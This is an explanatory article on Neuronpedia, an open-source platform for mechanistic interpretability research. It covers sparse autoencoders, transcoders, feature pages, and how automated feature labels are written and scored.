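# Neuronpedia: a shared platform for interpretability research

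## What is Neuronpedia, and how did it begin?

Neuronpedia is a free, open-source website for studying the inside of language models. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer who had founded a privacy startup, created it in 2023. Researchers use it for mechanistic interpretability, which means trying to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by examining the numbers it computes along the way.

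According to Neuronpedia's *Introduction*, the site is a public database of material from inside models and a set of free tools for testing ideas about how those models work. Neuronpedia runs the models on its own servers, so visitors need only a web browser, not a GPU (the specialised processor that most work with language models requires). Programmers can use the same data and functions through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another.

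The site covers open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. A typical page describes one small unit inside a model. One page covers a unit in GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The unit seems to respond to Star Wars. A visitor can type in a sentence about Obi-Wan and Palpatine and check that the unit becomes active on those names.

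Despite the site's name, that unit is a feature rather than a neuron. Most of Neuronpedia's history makes sense only once the difference is clear.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers (768 in GPT-2 Small). The model then passes the vector through a stack of layers (12 in GPT-2 Small). Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

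Each layer has two main parts. The attention heads move information from one token position to another. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately and contains the neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple curve. The result is the neuron's activation. More generally, an activation is any number, or vector of numbers, that the model computes internally while processing a token. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons per layer, or 36,864 in all.

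It is hard to understand such a model by listing what each neuron responds to, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and knowing that one is active tells them little about what the model is processing.

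The usual explanation is superposition. As Google PAIR, a research group at Google, describes this hypothesis, models often need to represent more features than they have neurons. They can do this because, although a 768-dimensional space has at most 768 directions that are all at right angles to one another, it has far more that are *nearly* at right angles. If only a few concepts are present at any one token, a model can give each concept its own direction with only slight interference between them. Each neuron then takes part in many directions at once, which would produce the mixture of citations and Korean. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls superposition the likely cause of polysemantic neurons.

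### What a sparse autoencoder does

If models store concepts as directions, researchers need a way to find those directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small, separate network built to find them. It learns a large set of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Its encoder computes how strongly each direction is present, and its decoder adds the directions back together.

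In the notation of Shu and colleagues, the encoder takes an activation vector z and computes

h = ReLU(z · W_enc + b_enc)

Here W_enc is a table of learned weights, b_enc is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU is a function that replaces every negative number with zero. The result h has one entry for each feature. If z has d numbers and h has m, then m is much larger than d. The decoder computes

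ẑ = h · W_dec + b_dec

where each row of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one feature. Training then adjusts all the weights to make the following loss as small as possible:

L = ‖z − ẑ‖² + α · ‖h‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rewritten one. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the sizes of all the entries in h, multiplied by a constant α that the researcher chooses.

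A small example shows what the penalty achieves. Take an activation vector with only two numbers, z = (2.8, 2.4), and an SAE with four features. Their decoder directions are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (0.6, 0.8) and D = (−0.8, 0.6), and all offsets are zero. Suppose that the encoder has learned the weights (1, −0.75) for A, (−1, 1) for B, (0, 1.25) for C and (−0.8, 0.6) for D. It then computes:

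- A: 2.8 × 1 − 2.4 × 0.75 = 1.0
- B: −2.8 + 2.4 = −0.4, which ReLU turns into 0
- C: 2.4 × 1.25 = 3.0
- D: −2.8 × 0.8 + 2.4 × 0.6 = −0.8, which ReLU turns into 0

Two of the four features are active. The decoder adds 1.0 × (1, 0) to 3.0 × (0.6, 0.8) and gets (2.8, 2.4), the original vector. Other combinations are possible, but with α = 0.01 they cost more:

| Rewriting of (2.8, 2.4) | Reconstruction error | Sum of activations | Loss |
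| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 × A + 3.0 × C | 0 | 4.0 | 0.040 |
| 2.8 × A + 2.4 × B | 0 | 5.2 | 0.052 |
| 3.6 × C alone | 0.64 | 3.6 | 0.676 |

A and B together reproduce the vector as exactly as A and C do, so the reconstruction error alone cannot separate the two answers. The penalty is lower for A and C. Using C alone would be sparser still, but it loses too much of the vector. The example also shows superposition on a small scale. The first number in the vector, 2.8, is the sum of 1.0 from A and 1.8 from C, and somebody who looked only at that number could not tell the two contributions apart.

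Real SAEs do not reproduce activations exactly. Shu and colleagues note that a higher α gives sparser results but loses information, while a lower α reconstructs activations better but leaves features that are harder to interpret. Some later designs enforce sparsity directly. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps only the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Neuronpedia hosts several kinds of SAE.

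Interpretability researchers call one entry of h, together with its decoder direction, a feature, though many papers call it a latent. Neuronpedia's older documentation page *SAE Features* describes each one as a "thing that the model knows", which is a stronger claim than the mathematics supports. Training ensures only that the direction helps reconstruct activations using few active features. Researchers have to check case by case whether it matches a concept and whether the model uses it.

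SAEs suit a shared website because nobody has to tell them in advance which concepts to look for. *An Introduction to SAEs and their Variants for Mech Interp* points out that researchers can therefore train an SAE once and reuse its features for many purposes, and it names Neuronpedia as a project that grew out of this. SAEs also produce too many features for anyone to handle on paper. Joseph Bloom, a researcher who became central to the site in 2024, trained SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small with about 300,000 features in total, or roughly 25,000 per layer, although the residual stream at each layer is a vector of only 768 numbers.

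### How a transcoder differs

Neuronpedia also hosts transcoders, which look much like SAEs but have a different target. An SAE takes in an activation vector and tries to return the same vector. A transcoder takes in whatever an MLP takes in, and tries to return what the MLP would put out. If x is the input to the MLP and ŷ is the transcoder's output, the loss becomes

L = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + α · ‖h‖₁

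Suppose an MLP turns (2.8, 2.4) into (−0.5, 2.0). An SAE on the MLP's input would be trained to reconstruct (2.8, 2.4), while a transcoder would be trained to produce (−0.5, 2.0) from that input.

The change matters because an SAE feature describes the model's state at one point, while a transcoder feature describes a step in its computation. A transcoder feature's encoder weights show which input directions activate it, and its decoder direction shows what it adds to the residual stream. Researchers can replace the MLP with the transcoder and trace how one feature influences another across layers. The site's circuit-tracing tool depends on this. However, a transcoder only approximates the MLP, so conclusions about the transcoder apply to the MLP only as far as the approximation is accurate.

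### The 2023 reference and the labelling game

Neuronpedia started with neurons. In 2023 OpenAI published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a project in which GPT-4 wrote a short text explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in a GPT-2 model. OpenAI released the explanations along with tools for viewing them and code for writing and scoring new ones. To score an explanation, a language model uses it to predict how active the neuron will be on each token of some text. The score depends on how well the predictions match the real activations, as The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* reports.

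In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) recalls building the site in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. He combined data and code from OpenAI's Superalignment initiative with data from Neuroscope, an earlier website by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda that shows the texts on which each neuron is most active. William Saunders gave him informal advice. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reports that OpenAI's explanations covered GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the family. That model has more than eight times as many neurons as GPT-2 Small, so the figure of 307,200 does not apply to this first version of the site.

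The reference soon turned into a game. Lin wanted to find out whether the public could explain neurons, and whether their explanations could later be used to train models to explain neurons accurately. Players saw one neuron at a time, with the texts that activated it most, and either voted for an existing explanation or wrote a new one. The game grew into a role-playing game with pixel art, collectibles, leaderboards and an item shop.

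Lin reports that the site collected over 10,000 explanations from users, and that half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. This is plausible, since OpenAI had itself found that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than humans. But the count is Lin's own, and the comparison was not blind. Lin explained in comments at the time of the game that the site displayed existing explanations by default to avoid duplicates, and he accepted that this carried some risk of confirmation bias. A player could therefore read GPT-4's explanation first and improve on it. GPT-4's explanations were also not a demanding standard, since *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found high error rates even among those to which OpenAI's method assigned the most confidence.

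Polysemantic neurons caused problems in the game from the beginning. One player proposed a special symbol for listing separate meanings, giving the example of a neuron that responded both to the letter c in the middle of a word and to the names of towns near Berlin. Lin replied that an explanation joining the two with "or" should receive a score based on both, but he was unsure whether such a neuron should have one explanation or two. He also agreed that the "skip" button was inadequate, because skipping a neuron did not record the useful information that it had too many meanings.

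Scoring an explanation cost about $0.24, which Lin paid himself, so he limited each player to three new explanations a day and later raised the limit to ten.

Lin says he closed the game because, though interesting, it served only one facet of one research question, and he wanted to be useful to more researchers. He doesn't give polysemanticity or cost as the reason, but cost alone would have made the game hard to extend to SAEs. At $0.24 each, one scored explanation for every feature the site hosted at its 2024 relaunch would have cost more than $140,000.

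### The turn to sparse autoencoders in 2024

The site already held a few thousand SAE features during the game period, from early work by Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Riggs and others, but SAEs only became its main purpose in early 2024. Lin credits the new direction to Bloom, then an independent researcher in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, where Nanda mentored him.

Bloom had released a set of SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 Small. Without being asked, Lin generated activation data for about the first 3,000 features in each of the 12 layers and put them on the site, then told Bloom in a comment under his post. He named the set RES-JB, for "Residuals by Joseph Bloom". Later he did the same with transcoders by Jacob Dunefsky and Philippe Chlenski, uploading one layer with about 22,000 feature pages. That upload had no automatic labels or histograms at first, and Lin had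 checked only the first few pages by hand. The site grew in this period as researchers released the weights of SAEs and transcoders and Lin turned them into pages that anyone could open.

The relaunch post, *Announcing Neuronpedia*, argued that engineering work could slow research down or prevent it altogether. Even for a model as small as GPT-2 Small, researchers had to produce and store hundreds of thousands of pages, label the features and keep track of what they had learned. The post compared the site to shared genomics databases, which let biologists store and analyse common data. At that point Neuronpedia hosted more than 600,000 feature pages. About half came from Bloom's SAEs, and the post also lists a set of SAEs that Connor Kissane and Robert Krzyzanowski had trained on the outputs of attention layers. The post described the labels that GPT-3.5-Turbo had written for Bloom's features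 as "not currently amazing". The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker in the effective altruism movement, had provided a year of funding. Lin worked full-time on engineering and design, and Bloom helped with direction and product management.

*Announcing Neuronpedia* acknowledged the risk of building a site around one method, saying that if SAEs turn out to be bad, the site should help the field find out quickly. A reader suggested that SAEs might pick up patterns in the text rather than in the model, so that a feature would reflect things that happen to occur together in the data. A reply under the post cited a test in which Anthropic trained SAEs on an untrained model with random weights. Those SAEs still produced features, many of them for single tokens such as "span" or "file", but the results looked noticeably different in some respects from those for a trained model. This is some evidence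 that SAEs capture more than the text, but it does not show how much more, and the person replying was "a bit confused" about how to state the question precisely.

The API dates from the same period. At first, a user inserted a short extra path into the address of a feature page and received the page's data in a format that programs can read. Lin asked people not to do this 100,000 times in a loop and offered to send them bulk data instead. Neuronpedia dates the API to March 2024 and describes it as the world's first for interpretability, a claim that the early date makes believable.

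Over the following year, Lin worked with independent researchers, universities and companies to add more models and more kinds of data. In March 2025 he published the site's code and datasets.

### How large the database is

All of the size figures come from Neuronpedia itself, and they do not all count the same things.

| Date | Models | Contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2024 | GPT-2 Small | More than 600,000 feature pages |
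| 31 March 2025 | 11 | More than 60 million features and similar units, 50 million labels and 3 billion activations; over 4 terabytes |
| Autumn 2026 | 40 entries in the model list | Over 5 terabytes |
| November 2026, neurons only | 9 or 10 | 8.6 million MLP neurons, with 1.3 million community explanations |

The number of features on Neuronpedia grew about a hundredfold between early 2024 and March 2025. Growth since then is harder to judge. The home page lists 40 entries, more than three times as many as in March 2025, ranging from Pythia-70M, a research model with 70 million parameters, to models such as Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But the list counts versions of a model separately, and the Gemma 3 family alone takes up ten entries. The stated volume of data has grown only from "4+" to "five+" terabytes over the same period, so the newer entries probably hold much less data on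 average than the older ones, although the figures are too rounded to say how much less.

Neuronpedia held over 60 million features and similar units in March 2025, according to Lin, and it has added many models since. The home page gives no current total for features, but it offers a search over 50,000,000 of them. That lower number may be out of date, or it may cover only the features that the search can reach, so the database has not necessarily shrunk.

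Neuronpedia's sources also differ slightly on how many models its 8.6 million neurons come from. Its undated documentation gives 10, while the title of a 9 November 2026 post on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, gives 9. The blog may have counted only newly added models, while the documentation also included GPT-2 Small, which had been on the site since 2023. GPT-2 Small's 36,864 neurons would be too few to change the rounded total. This is a guess, so the number of models can only be given as "9 or 10".

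The November 2026 release returned the site to the units it had started with, at more than 200 times the original scale. It also brought back community explanations, this time 1.3 million, compared with about 10,000 from the game's players.

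## What does a feature page show?

Every feature on Neuronpedia has its own page, which collects evidence about when the feature is active and how it affects the model's output. One example is feature 7013 in layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, from the SAEs that Bloom trained on the residual stream. It seems to respond to words about neurons in the brain. Its page on Neuronpedia includes the following:

| Part of the page | Feature 7013 |
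| --- | --- |
| Labels | "references to neurons in brain-related contexts"; "references to neurons and their characteristics" |
| Activation density | 0.033% |
| Output tokens with the highest scores | " neurons" (3.47), " neuron" (3.05), " neuronal" (2.27), " hippocamp" (1.71), " cortical" (1.69) |
| Output tokens with the lowest scores | " Vend" (−0.85), "aid" (−0.77), "weather" (−0.72), "edd" (−0.72), " Carnival" (−0.71) |

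Some of these tokens begin with a space because GPT-2 treats " neuron" and "neuron" as different tokens.

A feature page normally also shows the passages of text on which the feature was most active, along with two histograms, one of the feature's activation strengths and one of the scores of all the output tokens. For many features, a language model wrote the label after reading the strongest passages, since a typical SAE has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, according to *DECODE* (2026).

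### How the site produces each part

Neuronpedia computes most of the page in advance, in four steps:

1. The software takes a sample of text. For Bloom's layer 9 SAE, Neuronpedia gives the sample as 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. They come from OpenWebText, a collection of scraped web pages.
2. It runs GPT-2 Small on each prompt and records the activation vector at every token, at the point in the model that the SAE covers.
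3. It passes each vector through the SAE's encoder, which returns one number for each of the 24,576 features.
4. For each feature, it saves the passages with the highest numbers, counts how often the number is above zero, and sorts the non-zero numbers into a histogram.

The count in the last step gives the activation density. Feature 7013 has a density of 0.033%, so it is active on about one token in 3,000. If the sample for layer 0 was as large as the one for layer 9, the feature was active on about 1,040 tokens.

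This is an ordinary density for the SAE. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom (2024) reported that about 12 features in the layer 0 SAE are active on any one token, an average density of 0.05%. He considered features active on more than 1% of tokens mostly uninterpretable. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) later argued that even features active on 10% or 50% of tokens can reflect real computation in the model, so high density alone is not a reason to dismiss a feature.

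Running these steps for every feature takes a lot of computing power. Decode Research, which develops the software, sought a separate grant to produce the pages for one new collection of SAEs, according to Manifund's *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*.

The passages that activate a feature most strongly cover only the top of its range, so the design Neuronpedia follows also samples passages with weaker activations. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) divided the range from zero to a feature's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and drew passages from each. If the maximum were 22, one group would hold passages with activations between 0 and 2, the next between 2 and 4, and so on. Purely random sampling would work less well because weak activations usually far outnumber strong ones.

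The list of output tokens doesn't depend on the text sample at all. The software computes it from the weights alone, with the formula

score(t) = d · u_t

Here d is the feature's decoder direction, and u_t is the vector for token t in GPT-2's unembedding matrix, the table that the model uses to turn its final vector into logits. If a feature's direction is (0.6, 0.8) and a token's vector is (2, 2.5), the token's score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 3.2. A token with the vector (−1, 0) has a score of −0.6. The software scores every token in the vocabulary, then lists the ten highest and the ten lowest. Researchers call this method the logit lens.

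### Output tokens at an early layer

A score of 3.47 for " neurons" means that each unit of activation would raise that token's logit by 3.47 if the feature's direction reached the end of the model unchanged and there were no rescaling step just before the logits. But every later layer reads the residual stream and can strengthen, cancel or reuse that direction. According to Neuronpedia, the layer 0 SAE reads the residual stream before the first layer runs, so all 12 layers come between feature 7013 and the output.

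Taken literally, the scores for feature 7013 make little sense. The feature is presumably active on the token " neurons", so the scores would mean that GPT-2 Small becomes much more likely to output " neurons" again right after that token. English text rarely repeats a noun like that, so a trained model should not predict it.

A better explanation for the list is that GPT-2 uses the same table of vectors to represent the tokens it reads and to score the tokens it might write. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* points out that Bloom's layer 0 SAE therefore finds directions among the token vectors. The highest scores go to tokens whose vectors point in roughly the feature's direction. The list for feature 7013 therefore mostly shows which tokens activate the feature, and it is poor evidence about what the feature makes the model write.

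The SAE's position also limits what the labels can mean. Before the first layer runs, attention has not yet brought in information from the surrounding words, so the vector at each position contains only information about the token and its place in the text. Feature 7013 therefore cannot distinguish a neuron in a brain from a neuron in an artificial network. The first label's phrase "brain-related contexts" may describe the passages accurately, but that context comes from the web pages that use the word, and the feature does not detect it.

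The list deserves more weight for features in later layers. Feature 16613 in layer 9 of the same set has only three layers between it and the output. Its ten highest-scoring tokens all begin with the letter m, including "M", "MN" and "mic", while its two labels describe names and other proper nouns. The list and the labels can both be right, since a feature may respond to one thing and promote another.

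The scores can overstate a feature's influence. Bricken and colleagues point out that the effect may be too small to matter, or that the feature may be active only where other features have already made the same tokens very unlikely. They checked by setting features to zero and measuring how the model's predictions changed. But their model had only one layer, so a feature's effect on the logits was close to linear, and they acknowledged that the argument is less secure for larger models.

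The ten highest tokens can also give too narrow an impression of what a feature promotes. Judging by its page, feature 89 in layer 8 seemed to promote tokens made of a space and two capital letters. When *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* plotted the scores of all tokens, the feature appeared to promote tokens in capitals generally. The histogram of output scores on each page partly guards against this mistake, but it doesn't show which tokens are in which bar.

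A newer method, *Query Lens*, also counts a feature's indirect effects through later parts of the model. It reports coherent sets of tokens for features that the logit lens leaves uninterpretable.

### Identifiers, live tests and sharing

The full identifier of feature 7013, gpt2-small@0-res-jb:7013, gives the model, the SAE and the feature's index within that SAE. The SAE's part, 0-res-jb, combines the layer (0), the kind of activation (RES) and the author (JB). According to Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder* page, the 12 SAEs in RES-JB form an SAE set, meaning they apply one method to the same kind of activation at different layers. One or more sets make up a release, which usually corresponds to a research paper.

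The index identifies a feature only in combination with the other parts of the identifier. RES-JB has a feature 7013 in each of its 12 layers, and these features are unrelated because Bloom trained each SAE separately. In November 2026, Neuronpedia listed eight releases for GPT-2 Small alone. Each page's web address contains the same parts as the identifier, so a researcher who cites a feature can send readers directly to the evidence.

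Visitors can also test any feature on a text of their own, as in the Star Wars example. Other parts of the page help people to share what they find:

- Users can comment on a feature, bookmark it, or add it to a list with a description.
- A link posted in Slack or Twitter produces a preview image of the page.
- Authors can embed the page in another website and choose whether to include the labels, histograms, passages and test field.

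The page can also list the features in an SAE whose directions are most similar to that of the displayed feature. This is useful because several features often represent one concept together.

### Where the design came from

Anthropic published interactive pages of this kind with *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023, covering every feature in 90 separately trained sets. The pages showed passages that activated each feature and its output scores, as Neuronpedia does. They also showed how the probability of each token changed when the researchers removed the feature.

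Callum McDougall, an interpretability researcher, reproduced the design in open-source code, and Bloom used it to present his SAEs in early 2024. McDougall then formally announced the code as a library in *SAE-VIS* (2024). Lin commented under the *sae-vis announcement post* that Neuronpedia had been using the library extensively. Decode Research later adapted it into *SAEDashboard*, which can handle more features and produces data in the format Neuronpedia needs.

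The shared design makes features from different research groups easier to compare, but it also gives their pages the same weaknesses. The most important weakness involves the passages at the top of the page.

### What the strongest passages leave out

The strongest passages on a feature page cover less of a feature's behaviour when the feature is active more often. Suppose a page shows the 20 passages on which a feature is most active. Feature 7013 has about 1,040 active tokens in the sample, so these passages would represent the top 2%. Feature 16613 has a density of 0.611%, or about 19,000 active tokens, so 20 passages would represent only the top 0.1%.

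Feature 7013 is active on about one token in 3,000, or 330 per million, which seems far too many for the words "neuron" and "neurons" alone in general web text. The feature is probably active on many other tokens, most likely at lower strengths. Some of these may be tokens from the output list, such as " cortex" and " dopamine", but those words aren't common either. Passages from the lower activation intervals would show what the rest are.

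Bricken and colleagues measured how much a feature's behaviour can change with the strength of its activation. One of their features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises to 98% where the activation is above 5 and falls to 25% where the feature is barely active. Somebody who read only the passages with the strongest activations would conclude that the feature responds almost exclusively to Arabic script.

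Bricken and colleagues argued that strong activations still matter most because, in their one-layer model, a larger activation has a larger effect on the output. Most of the feature's total activation also came from Arabic text. It is therefore reasonable to look at the strongest activations first, but not to look only at those. They also noted that many polysemantic neurons appear to have a single meaning until someone checks their weaker activations.

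A more recent test suggests that the problem persists with SAE features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, examined 56 features from SAEs trained on SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. They divided each feature's activations into ten groups by strength. A person then saw five passages, four of which activated the feature at similar strengths, and had to pick out the one that did not. People were right 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time with the strongest activations, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy was lower for weak activations but still well above chance, so these were harder to interpret but not just noise.

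In a second version, all five passages activated the same feature, but one came from a different part of the range of activation strengths. If a feature meant the same thing at every strength, picking out the odd passage should be no easier than guessing, which succeeds 20% of the time. When four passages came from the strongest group and one from the weakest, the language model Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one 51% of the time. Paulo and Belrose concluded that most of the features could not be simple on-off detectors of a single concept.

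The evidence is limited because the researchers served as the human judges and the model was small. But the result fits the Arabic example and supports reading several parts of a feature's range before accepting a label.

Activating passages, even the weak ones, also cannot show where a feature fails to activate. The Arabic feature, for example, missed five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the". A different feature was active in exactly those places.

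### How the text sample changes the result

The choice of text can mislead readers too. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this with neuron 221 in the final layer of BERT, an earlier language model from Google. When they used questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated the neuron most strongly were about the meanings of songs. With sentences from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with dates. With sentences from novels, they described characters taking objects out of bags and pockets. Each dataset suggested a clear meaning for the neuron, but the three meanings were unrelated.

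To find out how common this was, the researchers ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four datasets. They collected the ten sentences with the highest activations for each of 25 neurons and 33 random directions in the model's activation space, and added 29 sets of ten random sentences. Two annotators looked for patterns in each set without knowing whether its sentences were random or top examples. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, but in only 14% of the random sets. However, the patterns depended on the dataset, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

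In the study, annotators agreed on a pattern in 82% of the sets for random directions, about as often as for neurons. A clear theme among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction has any special role in the model.

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed three causes of the illusion. First, the datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the most extreme sentences in a given direction come from a different region in each dataset. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at any extreme tend to resemble one another. Third, annotators differed widely in how readily they saw patterns. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences farthest from the others supplied 48% of the top examples, but removing them did not eliminate the illusion.

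These results don't transfer directly to Neuronpedia, because the study used neurons and whole-sentence vectors rather than SAE features at individual tokens. But a Neuronpedia page uses the same kind of evidence. For RES-JB, Neuronpedia drew the passages from OpenWebText, which Bloom also used to train the SAEs. A feature that looks specific on OpenWebText might respond to something else in computer code or legal documents, and the page wouldn't show it.

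A more varied sample makes the illusion less likely. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and checked that the top examples for each neuron came from at least two of them. The paper noted that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

*Announcing Neuronpedia* warned that the strongest examples can mislead and gave this as the reason for offering live tests. Bloom also encouraged newcomers to look for pages that give a false impression. In a live test, users can try text from outside the sample, or kinds of text that they expect to activate the feature but that don't appear in the passages shown. This can reveal missing cases like the "al-" prefix, but only if someone thinks to try them.

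For feature 7013, a user could start by testing "The cortical neuron" and "The artificial neuron". The word "neuron" is in the same position in both, so its activation should be identical, and "brain-related contexts" could then be removed from the label. Testing a longer text on an unrelated subject would help show which other words contribute to the feature's activation rate of one token in 3,000.

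## Where do the labels come from, and how accurate are they?

Language models write nearly all the labels on Neuronpedia. The wording depends on which model wrote the label and what information it received. For example, feature 130263 in layer 11 of Llama 3.1 8B has two labels. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "lens", while OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a full sentence about camera equipment, naming "lens" as the strongest case and "aperture" as a related word. A user can test which label is better. If o4-mini's is right, the feature should be active on "aperture" and probably not on "contact lens".

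### OpenAI's token-activation method

Until June 2025, Neuronpedia mainly used the method that OpenAI had published in 2023. It has four steps:

1. The software selects texts on which the feature is strongly active.
2. It splits each text into tokens and pairs every token with its activation, rescaled to run from 0 to 10.
3. It sends these pairs to a language model and requests a short description of what the active tokens have in common.
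4. It saves the reply as the label.

According to Neuronpedia's page on the *oai_token-act-pair* method, Lin adapted OpenAI's code for newer models and kept the default prompts.

The page also shows labels that several models wrote for the same feature. For feature 5461 in layer 6 of Gemma 2B, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o both wrote labels about small and medium-sized businesses. For feature 3553 in the same layer, both wrote labels about place names, while GPT-4o-mini wrote one about economic agreements and negotiations. The passage beside all three labels comes from a reference to the journal *Science of the Total Environment*, and neither description fits it well.

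### Labels that use the output tokens

The tokens that activate a feature sometimes reveal little about it, because the feature has more to do with what comes next. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, gives the example of feature 14110 in a layer 20 transcoder for Gemma 2 2B. With OpenAI's method, even Claude 3.7 Sonnet could only label it "citation numbers", although the token right after every activation peak was "8".

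Lin's new method, np_max-act-logits, therefore gives the labelling model more information. Lin and the settings on Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* page describe four kinds:

- the token at which the feature is most active in each text
- the token that follows each of these peaks
- the ten output tokens with the highest scores
- 24 tokens of text around each peak

The labelling model looks for a pattern in these lists. If the tokens after the peaks share one, it writes "say" followed by the pattern, which is why it labelled feature 14110 "say 8".

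That label is less certain than it sounds. Lin notes that the feature's top output tokens were unrelated to the number 8. The feature might still promote an 8 indirectly, through later layers, or it might only be active where an 8 tends to follow. The method shows only that an 8 comes next in the sampled texts. To find out whether the feature makes the model write an 8, somebody would have to change the feature's activation.

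The output tokens were more useful for feature 5943 in layer 21. OpenAI's method had described it as a mix of locations, political words and code. Its top output tokens were all cities, so the new label is "cities". This label is easier to read, but it doesn't show that it is based on output tokens. A reader would naturally assume that the feature responds to cities, but the output tokens only suggest that it promotes them.

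Lin also wanted shorter labels, partly because they have to fit into crowded displays such as attribution graphs. The prompt includes examples of padding to avoid, and the software trims the reply. One label went from 23 words to one, "sounds". Lin acknowledged that the method might miss subtle patterns that run over longer texts, because it is designed to produce short labels and often works from lists of tokens rather than their full context, though he had not yet found a clear example.

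Some labels on the site look too short to be useful. For feature 1 in layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "con" and GPT-4.1 nano wrote "science/tech". The passage shown beside both labels describes a study population that was "non-consecutively included". "Con" probably names the active token, and "science/tech" describes the subject of the surrounding text.

### The general explainer

Neuronpedia later added np_acts-logits-general, which uses the same information with fewer instructions and examples. On the method's page, Neuronpedia explains that this approach relies more on the labelling model's intelligence and recommends Gemini 2.0 Flash or better.

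One failed label on that page reveals much of the prompt. For feature 262094 in a layer 5 transcoder for Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite repeated its instructions and wrote out its analysis, and the site saved all of it as the label. The instructions call for 3 to 20 words, with no lists of tokens and no phrases such as "words related to". The feature's peak tokens included "Lookout", "alan", "something", "locked" and "DIAG". Gemini tried several patterns, rejected each, and broke off at "Let's reconsider".

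The repeated instructions give the labelling model no way to report that there is no pattern. The "skip" button in the 2023 game had a similar fault. When there is no pattern, the model will usually produce a short, plausible label, which is harder to recognise as a failure than a page of abandoned analysis.

Other labels from the same model fail less dramatically. One reads "Shakiness, Shakuntala, Shakadang, Shakshuka, Shakira", although a better label would be "words beginning with Shak".

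### How a label receives a score

All the common scoring methods test whether a label helps someone predict when the feature is active. In OpenAI's method, called simulation, a language model predicts a text's activations from the label alone. The score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations a and the predicted activations s:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

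Here ā and s̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activations, and 0 means no linear relationship. Suppose two labels for a feature lead to these predictions:

| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "lens" | Predicted from "camera equipment" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| camera | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| lens | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| was | 0 | 0 | 0 |
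| cracked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Correlation** | | **0.98** | **0.76** |

"Lens" scores higher even though it misses the weak activation on "camera", because the strongest activation dominates the correlation.

Simulation can give an accurate "say" label a low score. For example, a feature labeled "say 8" might be active only on "page" in the text "see page 8." If the scoring model uses that label to predict activation on the 8 itself, the prediction is one token late, and the correlation across the four tokens is −0.33.

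Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, developed tests that need less compute. Their paper, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2024), argued that a good label should mainly separate texts that activate a feature from texts that don't. In their detection test, a model reads the label and decides whether each whole text activates the feature. In fuzzing, the model sees texts with some tokens highlighted and decides whether the highlighting is correct. Neuronpedia calls its versions of these tests eleuther_recall and eleuther_fuzz, according to *Semantic Regexes* (2025).

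In a typical detection set-up, used in *Sparse Transformer* (2026), GPT-4o-mini described a neuron and then classified 20 new texts, of which 10 activated the neuron and 10 did not. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines the score as the share of texts that the model classifies correctly. If the model correctly classifies 7 of the 10 texts that activate the neuron and 9 of the 10 that do not, the score is (7 + 9) / 20 = 0.80. Guessing scores 0.50 on average.

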